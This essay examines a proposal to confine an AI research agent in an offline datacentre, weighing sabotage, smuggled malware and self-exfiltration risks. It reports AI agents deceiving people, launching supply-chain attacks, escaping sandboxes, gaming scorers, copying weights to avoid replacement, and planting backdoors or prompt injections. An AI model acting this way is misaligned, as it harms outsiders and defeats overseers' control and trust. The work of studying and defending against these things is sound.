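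Sabotage takes several actions because the paper has to pass checks. The developers train a copy of the model as a checker, using questions such as whether the paper contains untrue claims. They then run several debates about the paper and use it only if it passes every time. To report a false 98% convincingly, the agent would have to make its data, analysis and text consistent. Its actions would also have to look innocent, because debates cover its work during the run as well.

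Repeating the debate makes a false paper much more likely to be caught, provided each debate has an independent chance of exposing it. A false paper that passes a single debate 90% of the time would pass twenty in a row only about 12% of the time, and one that passes half the time would do so about once in a million. But if all the judges share a blind spot that hides the falsehood, the paper will pass however many debates are held. Buhl and colleagues therefore argue that a successful saboteur would need a paper whose falsehood the judges would miss very reliably, and they want to show by threat modelling that the agent can't produce one.

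They do not propose a value for Z. The Gemini case gives some idea of how low Z might be without such checks. Replacing the file and leaving the change out of the summary were enough, which is two bad actions on a generous definition of "action". The datacentre's checks are largely meant to raise Z.

### A worked example

Suppose the agent takes n = 200 actions in a run, that each is bad with probability ε = 0.01, and that sabotage takes Z = 10 bad actions. The numbers are invented. On average the agent takes two bad actions per run. If one bad action makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of at least Z of them is

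P(X ≥ Z) = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = Z to n

where X is the number of bad actions and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i actions out of n. The answer is about 4 in 100,000.

That is the risk from one run. A developer who does 12-hour runs back to back in one datacentre completes 1,000 of them in about 16 months, and the chance of at least one successful sabotage rises to about 4%. Whether 4% is acceptable depends on how bad the outcome would be, and most people would want a much lower chance of a disaster.

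The result is also very sensitive to its inputs. Each row below changes one thing and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | Chance of sabotage in one run |
|---|---|
| None | 0.004% |
| The error rate is 0.05 | 55% |
| Sabotage takes 5 bad actions | 5% |
| Sabotage takes 2 bad actions | 60% |
| The run has 1,000 actions | 54% |
| Bad actions come in blocks of ten | 18% |

A developer will not know ε exactly. Suppose it is 95% sure that the error rate is 0.01 but allows a 5% chance that it is really 0.05. The chance of sabotage per run is then 0.05 × 0.55, or nearly 3%, which is almost 700 times the original figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the error rate is 0.05. Over 1,000 runs the chance of at least one sabotage is only about 9%, because the same misjudgement would apply to every run. But if the error rate is 0.05, more than half of the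 runs would produce sabotage, leaving the developer with hundreds of false papers.

Buhl and colleagues recommend using probability distributions for ε and Z in a real safety case, and the example shows why a single best guess is not enough. Better evidence about ε would reduce the risk more than a better agent would, because halving the 5% doubt halves the risk, whereas reducing the expected error rate from 0.01 to 0.001 would barely change it.

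Longer runs raise n directly and may also raise ε above estimates from short tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI restored limited access after it built new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

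### Random errors and a competent saboteur

The figure of 4 in 100,000 depends on bad actions being independent, which conflicts with the assumption that the agent is a maximally competent schemer. Such an agent could behave perfectly in four runs, take ten bad actions in the fifth, and still average two per run. Its chance of sabotage in a given run would then be 20%, about 5,000 times the figure for independent bad actions.

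If the developer knows only the average error rate, ε, the chance of Z or more bad actions in one run can be as high as nε/Z, which in the example is 200 × 0.01 ÷ 10 = 0.2. If the developer can guarantee that the error rate stays below ε in every run, the agent can take at most two bad actions per run, so sabotage that requires ten is impossible. Debate training seems more likely to limit the average than the rate in each run, because it rewards an agent for doing well across many cases.

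Tests on current models give some reason to expect bad actions to cluster even if the agent isn't scheming. UK AISI found that most of its models occasionally continued sabotage that they appeared to have started, and Lynch and colleagues saw models interfere with an experiment they objected to. An agent that objects to one project may take all its bad actions there.

### What could undermine the argument

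One of the defeaters Buhl and colleagues identify is that the agent becomes more capable while it works. The training that keeps its error rate down may also teach it new skills, and a more skilled agent may need fewer bad actions to carry out sabotage. In the example, the chance of sabotage rises from 0.004% to 5% if Z falls from 10 to 5, even though the agent is no less honest. A developer would therefore have to reassess Z after training updates as well as measure ε. Successive OpenAI models suggest that Z could change quickly. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it.

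Another defeater is a paper that misleads without saying anything false. The agent could accurately describe a test and report that the monitor caught 98% of the lies in it, but choose emphasis and wording that lead staff to expect the same result everywhere. The checker looks for untrue claims and would find none. This safety case defines an error as an incorrect answer, so misleading statements might not count towards ε, and the agent could make any number of them.

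Buhl and colleagues expect debates about the agent's actions during the run to help somewhat, because a judge can ask whether a misleading test was the right next step even if every sentence about it is true. They were also working on methods against errors that are harmless one by one and harmful together. Until those methods exist, the argument covers false papers better than it covers misleading ones. (A paper that is true, not misleading and still harmful is a separate problem for the three-way division.)

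The argument also assumes that bad actions from different runs can't add up. If the agent could combine the bad actions of five runs, it would have 1,000 actions and a 54% chance of reaching ten bad ones. With ten runs, the chance would be over 99%. Resetting the datacentre is supposed to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with the reset, or staff might not follow the procedure. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside verification that the developer follows the rules.

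Copies of the same model might also coordinate without exchanging messages. Each copy could work out what it would make sense for all of them to do, predict that the others will reach the same conclusion, and act on it. Two friends who lose each other in a city do something similar when they both go to the main station. Papers written this way could all bias the company's research in the same direction without any single paper being false enough to fail its check.

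Developers can also carry information from one run to the next. A reset clears the machines, but the papers are already outside, and a sensible research team bases its next question on the last result. If that question includes a false finding as background, the agent receives it as an established fact and can build on it. Buhl and colleagues fear that the agent's abilities might grow over time, which would also require some of its training to survive the reset. They suggest watching for suspicious correlations between outputs over long periods, but this would be hard to do well because honest papers on related questions also tend to agree.

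## Malicious code carried out with the results

Malicious code can do harm as soon as somebody opens a file, whereas a false paper can do harm only if somebody believes it. Buhl and colleagues describe a malicious code attack as malware (harmful software) that leaves the datacentre when the developers extract information.

Suppose the agent sends back its paper and the monitor itself, as a program for the company to install. The paper is accurate this time, and the monitor does catch 98% of deceptive behaviour. But when an engineer installs the monitor, it also searches the engineer's computer for passwords and sends them to an outsider.

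An attack like this has four stages, and it fails if any one of them fails. The harmful code must be in a file that the developers intend to take out of the datacentre. It must then get past any inspection they carry out, run on a machine outside, and have some effect, such as stealing data or altering other programs.

The developers have most control over the carrier and the outside machine, because they decide which kinds of file may leave and where staff open them. They can therefore use software to rebuild each document from its visible contents, which can destroy malware even if nobody has noticed it. This doesn't work against false papers, because the rebuilt document still contains the false claims.

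### Bugs, weaknesses and backdoors

Plenty of harmful code is not malicious code in this sense. The faulty scoring program, for instance, counts as research sabotage.

The monitor might also contain a weakness that the agent left by accident. For example, it might accept input without checking it, which would let an outsider take over the computer by sending the right text. Human programmers often make this kind of mistake, and an honest agent will too. Ordinary security reviews are fairly good at finding such mistakes because they tend to turn up in the same places. An agent that leaves a weakness on purpose can put it where reviewers rarely look and make it look like an accident.

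A backdoor meant to help a later model is harder to classify. Suppose the monitor works as its paper describes, except that it ignores any message containing a certain phrase. It steals nothing and may do no harm for a year, until the company's next model writes the phrase. The code is malicious because its purpose is to disable a safeguard on an outside machine. The case is also research sabotage, because the paper overstates how reliable the monitor is. A test on an isolated machine would probably miss the backdoor, since the monitor works normally until a message contains the phrase.

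### What each kind of output can do

The proposal has the agent send back something like a research paper but doesn't specify the type of file, which matters a great deal for security. AI research papers usually come with code, and a paper about a new training method might come with a trained model.

| Output | What can run | How well staff can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Nothing, unless a person or an AI assistant follows instructions in it | Well: staff can read all of it, and software can reject unexpected characters |
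| Formatted document | Scripts in some formats, or code that exploits a flaw in the program displaying the file | Moderately: the visible page is only part of the file |
| Code repository | All of it, since that is its purpose | Slowly, and reviewers also have to check how it is built and what it installs |
| Trained weights | In some formats, code that starts when the file loads; in others, only the model itself | Poorly: nobody can read the numbers, and tests cover only the situations tested |

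Plain text is the safest of these, but it is less safe than it used to be because many companies now have AI assistants that read documents and can also run commands. A paper could include a sentence written so that such an assistant mistakes it for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. The text could then cause the assistant to run harmful commands, and no virus scanner would flag it. To keep plain text safe, a developer would have to keep the paper away from any AI system with access to tools, or at least have a person read it first.

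Some common file formats for trained weights can run code when loaded, which developers can avoid by insisting on a format that stores only numbers. But weights in any format can contain a model trained to behave maliciously. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A research agent could train a similar model inside the datacentre and send it out as an experimental result, and staff who didn't know about the trigger would have little chance of finding it. A file of weights could also be a copy of the agent, and sending it out would then be self-exfiltration.

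### Moving files across the gap

Carrying files by hand does not make them safe. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at the Iranian uranium enrichment plant in Natanz, whose control systems had no internet connection. It could travel on USB sticks and inside the project files that engineers used to program industrial equipment, so people could bring it into the plant while doing their ordinary jobs. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien of the security company Symantec traced the infections back to five organisations in Iran, through which the malware apparently reached the plant (*W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, 2011).

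Stuxnet was designed to enter an isolated network from outside, whereas the agent would be trying to get out of one. The agent's task is harder in some respects, because it may not know which programs the staff use to open its files, and the developers reset the datacentre before it can find out whether an attack worked. However, it can try again in every run.

Government agencies have long moved files between mutually untrusted networks. Their guidance on exporting files mostly concerns leaked secrets, while their guidance on importing files concerns malware. The datacentre is the untrusted side here, so the company should treat every research paper that leaves it as an import from a hostile network.

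The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends one-way transfer for imports. A data diode can enforce this, typically with a transmitter at one end of an optical fibre and a receiver at the other, so that no signal can travel backwards. Malware that escapes then can't report to the agent or receive instructions from it over the same link. The developers still have to send in questions, but they can use a separate channel that carries nothing else.

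The centre also recommends converting complex files into simpler ones. For example, converting a document to page images or plain text removes any scripts and most other hidden content. However, the converter has to read the original file, and a malicious file might take over the converter. The recommended design therefore adds a second program that checks whether the converted file has exactly the expected structure. This program gives an attacker far less to exploit, because simple formats need only simple checks. The US National Security Agency has published guidance for individual formats, including PDF, that describes where in a file data or code can be hidden.

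Some files lose their value when converted. Agencies recommend opening these on an isolated machine that has no access to anything valuable and that staff wipe afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Information Security Manual* covers automated versions of this, in which software opens a file in a sealed environment and monitors it for suspicious behaviour. Malware can defeat such a test by waiting until it is over, or by doing nothing when it detects the test.

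These measures work much better for documents than for code. Converting a program to plain text doesn't change what it does when an engineer runs it. Isolation only postpones the company's decision about whether to trust the code, because a monitor that never leaves the isolated machine can't monitor anything.

Reading source code is not always enough to find malicious code. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, concluded that you "can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself". His example was a tampered compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into instructions for the machine. This compiler recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password during translation. It also recognises the source code of the compiler, and adds both tricks to any new compiler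 it produces. The programmer can then delete the tampering from the source, and anyone who rebuilds the compiler from this clean source still gets a corrupt one.

The agent could do something similar by altering the compiler in the datacentre and sending out a finished program with clean source code. The reset would remove the altered compiler but not the finished program, which would already be outside. Developers can deal with this fairly easily by refusing finished programs and building everything from source, using tools that have never been in the datacentre. In 2005 the computer scientist David A. Wheeler also described a way to check a suspect compiler. An engineer compiles its source with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source again, and compares the second result with the suspect compiler bit by bit. Neither measure helps if the malicious code is in the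 source and reviewers miss it.

### The July 2026 incident at AISI

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code past a human reviewer during a test at AISI, where Buhl and colleagues wrote their proposal. The main account is AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that agents try to break into, usually to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

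AISI had switched off the companies' filters against cyberattacks and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents used that access to act against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

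The most serious sequence was an attempted supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target is expected to use. Mythos 5 picked an open-source project on GitHub, researched its maintainers and created several fake identities. It then submitted what looked like an ordinary bug fix but contained a hidden program for installing malware (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*). A second fake account posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the change. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the code, and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to pick up.

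SC Media reported that Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old who was not part of the test, warned the maintainer about the malware. The agent used another fake account to discredit him. It denied wrongdoing, then replaced the malware with a new variant while publicly claiming to have corrected an innocent mistake. It also considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring of the agents as they worked. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

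One agent also left public messages on GitHub for other agents working on the same challenge. It explained how to reuse the accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and reused them. The datacentre's resets are meant to prevent this kind of cooperation between runs. Wiping the test machines would not have removed the messages from GitHub, and in the datacentre, any papers or code that developers carry back in could also pass messages between runs.

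### What the incident is evidence for

AISI had deliberately granted internet access, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separates the tests from AISI's other systems. The incident therefore provides no evidence that an agent could get code out of an offline datacentre. The agent was trying to complete its task and, as far as AISI could tell, was not pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

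The agent had also been asked to attack something. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." A research agent given a question about training methods hasn't been asked to attack anything. In some runs, AISI's instructions were faulty, and the agent wrongly concluded that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed.

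Even so, the incident is relevant to the middle stages of an attack. Mythos 5 disguised harmful code as useful work, found people who might run it, and adapted when one of them objected. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. An agent trying to attack its developers from inside a datacentre would need the same skills, but would not receive the replies that helped Mythos 5 adapt.

It is less clear whether Mythos 5 knew that its targets were real. In its reasoning it called them "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that belief affected the model's actions. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the maintainer was a real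 person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They call this motivated reasoning because the model's bad arguments always favoured carrying on. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI system, although many human programmers use such assistants.

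This finding is a problem for the datacentre proposal, which relies on honest answers. Mythos 5 often gave the correct answer when asked about its attack, but went ahead with it when not asked. The debates about each action should help, but Buhl and colleagues list how to get from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how other models behave. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outside target in 60% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% for Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never tried. The low rates for the newer Claude models may be real improvements, but these models also suspected more often that somebody was testing their alignment. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because the model concluded in 89% of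 samples that its tool results were fabricated.

The models also differed in why they held back. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to create an email account, so GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than it looks. These results also support isolating the agent, since practical obstacles seem to be the main thing preventing some models from attacking.

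In a separate incident, malicious code from Mythos 5 did run on other people's machines. Anthropic found that a misconfigured hacking test had left the model connected to the internet, although it had been told in its instructions that it was offline. The model published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. PyPI did not require approval before publication, so no maintainer could refuse the package.

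Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught this. Its live blocking monitors reliably stopped such behaviour, but a newer offline monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed it, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. A person or model inspecting the datacentre's outputs would do well to examine the files before reading the agent's explanation of them.

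AISI said in August that it intended to have the research organisation METR independently review its incident. By November it was sharing the transcripts with METR, but no review had appeared by early December 2026. METR has a separate agreement with Anthropic to investigate the PyPI case and three others.

### Why counting bad actions is not enough

Buhl and colleagues suggest that an argument similar to the one about research sabotage could cover the other threat models. For malicious code, however, the required number of bad actions, Z, may be very small.

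The debates that a false paper has to survive are about its claims, so malware in the same file could pass all of them. If writing one harmful file is enough, then Z is 1. In the earlier example, with 200 independent actions in a run and an error rate of 0.01, the chance of at least one bad action is about 87%. Most bad actions would be harmless slips, but a developer can't count on that under the worst-case assumption.

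Developers could raise Z by training a second checker to debate the code and the file itself. They would then depend on judges to recognise well-hidden malware, and these judges may share blind spots, as the judges of papers do.

A stronger argument would not depend on the error rate. If only plain text leaves the datacentre, and only people or AI systems without tools read it, the results cannot carry malware out, however often the agent misbehaves. A developer could support this claim with tests of the export system, a much more familiar kind of evidence than an estimate of ε.

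Under this restriction, the staff would have to write their own version of the monitor from the description in the paper. Copying long stretches of code from the text would again risk bringing out malicious code. Rewriting might take days, when the agent was supposed to save one or two weeks. That may be worthwhile for a short training recipe. For a large program, a company in a hurry will be tempted to take the agent's code and review it, and the safety argument then depends again on whether the reviewers notice what the agent has hidden.

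## Self-exfiltration from the datacentre

Buhl and colleagues define self-exfiltration as the agent escaping from the datacentre. An escaped copy of the agent could go on making new plans, whereas escaped malware can do only what the agent wrote it to do.

An AI model has normally escaped when a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is on a machine outside the datacentre. Whoever controls that machine can run the model without the company's monitoring or the continued training that keeps its error rate down. Resetting the datacentre would not help, because it would delete only the copy inside.

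### What counts as self-exfiltration

News reports often use "escape" for events in which no weights move. Suppose the agent finds a forgotten network connection and starts sending emails. It has broken out of its sandbox, but the model still runs in the datacentre and only its messages travel. The company can stop it by cutting the power, which would achieve nothing if the agent had already sent out its weights. (An agent that attacks outside systems from inside the building can still do serious harm, and it is not obvious where that belongs in the three-way division.)

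A spy who copies the weights from a company server may do as much damage as self-exfiltration would, but the agent plays no part in the theft, and preventing it is a job for ordinary security. If the agent persuades an employee to carry a disk of its weights out of the datacentre, that is self-exfiltration with a human helper. Theft of other data, such as passwords or test answers, is less serious in one respect, because such data can't act on its own.

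An unauthorised copy that runs inside the company is harder to classify. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has called this a rogue internal deployment. If the agent starts a second copy of itself within the datacentre, free of the debate training, the reset deletes it at the end of the run. If the copy runs on another of the company's clusters, the weights have left the datacentre but not the company. That still counts as self-exfiltration under Buhl and colleagues' definition, although the company is more likely to find the copy and shut it down.

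The proposal also keeps a second copy of the model, the oracle, outside the datacentre. Even perfect isolation of the agent would not protect the weights from a thief who attacked the oracle's machines.

### What the agent would need

To escape for good, the agent needs access to its weights, a channel to send them through, computers to run on and some way to keep running.

An agent in an offline datacentre can still have access to the weights. The model runs there, so the weights must be there too, and Buhl and colleagues let the agent use the datacentre's machines however it likes. Training also continues during the run, so some program inside must be able to change the weights. A developer could keep the weights on machines that the agent's programs can't reach, as companies commonly do with models they offer to the public. But this would be an extra safeguard, and it would limit the agent's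 freedom to use the datacentre.

Isolation mostly removes the channel for exfiltration. Without a network connection, the agent can get data out only through the outputs that developers carry out of the datacentre and any signals the building emits unintentionally.

Getting computers to run the stolen weights is a serious obstacle. A model with 1 terabyte of weights would need at least thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the weights. The agent can't rent or break into such machines from inside an offline datacentre. It would need an outside accomplice, or a malicious program carried out in an earlier output, to obtain them.

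The reset prevents the agent from keeping a copy running inside the datacentre. A copy outside would have to pay its bills, survive crashes and avoid discovery, and the datacentre's design does not make any of this harder.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists worried about programs leaking information long before anyone worried about AI models doing it. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on confidential data, for example to calculate a company's payroll. The customer wants the program to return the answer without passing any information to the program's owner. Lampson called constraining a program in this way the confinement problem.

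Self-exfiltration is usually harder to detect afterwards than research sabotage. Staff can recheck a paper with false results a year later, but they may never learn that a copy of the weights has left the datacentre. Customers of any program face the same problem, because they still have the wrong answers after it does bad work, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel:

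- *Storage channels* are places where the program can write something that others can read, such as a file.
- *Legitimate channels* carry information that is supposed to leave. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, because the owner receives a copy and the program could encode data in the amount.
- *Covert channels* are not meant for communication at all. A program can work the machine harder or less hard, and another program on the same machine can read the changes in speed as a message.

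People still cite the paper for its discussion of covert channels. A program can send information without a connection by affecting anything that somebody else can observe. With a suitable code, the message will get through however small the effect, though possibly very slowly.

Some of Lampson's remedies resemble features of the datacentre. A confined program must keep no memory between uses, and the datacentre's reset is meant to ensure this. The simplest sufficient rule is total isolation, where the program never calls any other program. Lampson thought this impractical on a shared computer, but the datacentre comes close because the agent has the whole building to itself.

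Another remedy is to let the customer determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. This works for a bill, which the customer can compute from a published price list. It can't work for a research paper, because the developers want the agent to decide what the paper says. But they can control some covert channels. For instance, if every run lasts exactly 12 hours, the agent can't send a message through its finishing time, though it could still send one by changing how much electricity the building uses.

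A developer may be unable to confirm that its list of channels is complete. Lampson thought there was "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel" in even a moderately complex system, and listed only the six examples that had come to mind. This is a problem for the premise that whatever leaves the datacentre is either an output or the agent itself. Lampson also noted that blocking every covert channel may take a lot of resources, and that a customer who can tolerate some leakage could use fewer by limiting how much information the channels can carry.

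### How long the weights would take to leave

Limiting capacity is especially useful against self-exfiltration because weights are so large. Suppose the weights take up 1 terabyte, each output is at most 1 megabyte, and the developers complete two runs a day. Then

1 terabyte ÷ 1 megabyte = 1,000,000 runs

1,000,000 runs ÷ 2 runs a day = 500,000 days ≈ 1,370 years

This estimate favours the agent because it assumes that every output consists entirely of weights, with no room for a paper. If the agent could hide data in only 1% of each file, it would need 137,000 years. The company would have replaced the model long before then, and continued training would have changed the weights between one exported piece and the next.

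Slow covert channels look harmless by the same reasoning. At one bit per second, a terabyte takes about 250,000 years.

The limit holds even if every action the agent takes is bad, because a terabyte of data can't fit into a megabyte. In this respect the argument is stronger than the one about research sabotage, which depends on the agent taking fewer than Z bad actions in a run. Companies have begun to use the idea with connected systems too. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had started to restrict the rate at which data can flow out of the computing environments that hold its weights.

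But the result depends heavily on what the developers allow out.

| Largest output per run | Runs needed | Time at two runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kilobytes, a plain-text paper | 10,000,000 | 13,700 years |
| 1 megabyte, a paper with figures | 1,000,000 | 1,370 years |
| 1 gigabyte, code with experimental data | 1,000 | 500 days |
| 100 gigabytes, a trained model | 10 | 5 days |

The size of the weights gives almost no protection if a company takes trained models out of the datacentre. Running many datacentres also weakens this protection. If 1,000 of them send 1-megabyte papers to the same place, the time needed to smuggle out the weights falls from 1,370 years to about 16 months.

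The figure of 1 terabyte may be too high as well, because the agent needs to send only enough for somebody to rebuild a useful model. A compressed copy might take up a quarter of the space, and a person who already had a similar model might need only the differences. A developer should therefore base the calculation on the smallest useful copy, though nobody knows exactly how small that is.

Even a sound limit protects only the weights. A megabyte of plain text holds roughly 170,000 words, enough for a password, a malicious program or a set of instructions for the oracle. Lampson was worried about leaks of confidential data, which can be short enough to get out through a very slow channel.

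The calculation also assumes that data can leave only through the outputs. If somebody leaves an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second network connection in place, a terabyte can leave in a little over two hours. The figure of 1,370 years assumes that the boundary holds, so it is not evidence that the boundary will hold.

### What tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in April 2025, tested the skills a model would need to replicate itself. Its tasks covered obtaining money and computers, getting weights out, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. It could copy weights past simple security. Models had more trouble passing the identity checks that some providers require and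 setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

Those results are now out of date. In December 2025 the institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that two leading models had succeeded in more than 60% of its self-replication tests, although it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working copy on other machines without human supervision, and adds a test scenario in which the model faces persistent threats of termination with limited resources.

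Replication and self-exfiltration are different skills. A model whose weights are public can copy itself without stealing them, so a high replication score is weak evidence that a model could escape a guarded datacentre. It does suggest that an escaped copy would have a fair chance of surviving.

A model's ability to exfiltrate itself is also separate from its inclination to try. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models a goal and let them discover that the company planned to replace them with a model with a different goal. Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to copy what looked like their own weights to another server. The weights were not real, and the instructions had strongly emphasised the goal, but the models chose this method themselves.

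A test of whether a model is inclined to break out of its sandbox can look more reassuring than it is. Suppose a company deliberately weakens a sandbox and finds that a model uses passwords or files from outside it in 3% of scenarios. This measures how often the model exploits an easy weakness, but not whether it could get out of a properly secured sandbox. Using a stray password is also a much smaller step than copying weights.

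A 3% rate would not be low for a system that works every day. If 100 independent runs each offered a similar opportunity, the model would have about a 95% chance of taking at least one.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who was responsible. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that observers consider the incident the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about.

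The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software from a shared service inside OpenAI that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the trouble back to training runs in May. One agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents that it could not open, and it attacked the service looking for a way to reach them. A few days later, another agent left a note on the service asking whether anybody had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and replied, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

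By late May some agents had used the service to get onto the internet, and an internal team had noticed one of them. On 27 June, staff investigated an alert and linked it to agents in a hacking test, but advised against stopping the test. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board, and resumed its tests on 7 July. The next day the agents had a new message board and a new way onto the internet.

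Between 10 and 13 July, they combined Hugging Face login details exposed online with previously unknown security flaws to run their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private test data. OpenAI calculated that they went from controlling a single program to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and OpenAI connected it to the attack a day later.

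Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records at OpenAI over six days. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that would score them. They already had the answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how the scorer worked.

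The agents could have done all of this without wanting to escape. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports stolen credentials, private data and control of servers, but no attempt by a model to take its own weights. In terms of the four requirements, the agents found a channel out and gained control of computers elsewhere, though not necessarily ones that could run a large model. They also regained access after OpenAI removed it. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found materials that earlier agents had left behind and used them to become administrators again.

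OpenAI could end the episode because the weights had stayed at the company. Locking them would not have stopped a copy running on someone else's machines. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the workloads it knew of and locked the weights. It stopped all use and training of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

Wijk and colleagues' evidence has limits. They agreed their questions with OpenAI, and most of these closely match ones they had published earlier, but OpenAI set the dates and could redact their account. They reported no important redactions beyond those they noted. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the records, and they could not rule out that it misled them. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained actions that agents had faked to test ways of deceiving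 the scorer. The faked actions that Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious, but a developer looking for signs of an escape would want records that the agent cannot alter.

### Broken, misconfigured and absent boundaries

Other incidents in 2026 attracted similar headlines, but not all of the models involved had to break out of anything. The table sorts the main cases.

| Incident | Boundary | What the models reached |
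|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking tests, July | Broken | Hugging Face and other outside services |
| OpenAI's model for long tasks, disclosed in July | Broken | GitHub |
| Anthropic's test of Claude Mythos Preview, disclosed in April | Broken | A researcher's email |
| Tests by the security firm Irregular | Misconfigured | A real website and three organisations' systems |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests, July | None, since the testers had granted access | Real people and organisations |

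Less is public about the other two broken boundaries. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused a separate pre-release model after it escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub. This was the long-task model whose unexpected failures led OpenAI to build new tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s most capable AI escaped its sandbox and emailed a researcher* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview escaped during internal testing and emailed a researcher to confirm it. Neither article reports that any weights moved.

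In the Irregular cases, the testers had connected the models to the internet by mistake, so the models had no barrier to break. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that an OpenAI model found and used login details for a real website, and that Anthropic's models gained access to the working systems of three organisations. Mythos 5 also had an internet connection it should not have had when it published malicious packages on PyPI.

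The cases in which agents broke through a boundary are the most relevant to whether a datacentre could hold a capable agent, but all of those boundaries were software barriers. OpenAI's sandboxes depended on a service that had its own external connection, and the agents got out through that service. A datacentre with no external connection contains nothing that can pass an agent's requests to the outside. Developers can copy the software the agent needs onto the machines before the run, so that they have no reason to add such a service later.

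Irregular's staff presumably believed that their misconfigured tests were set up correctly, and a developer could be just as wrong in believing that a datacentre is offline. Somebody should therefore try to connect to the outside from within the datacentre before each run. OpenAI now plans to have its own models test its isolation regularly, since a later change can open a gap in a system that was secure when staff first checked it.

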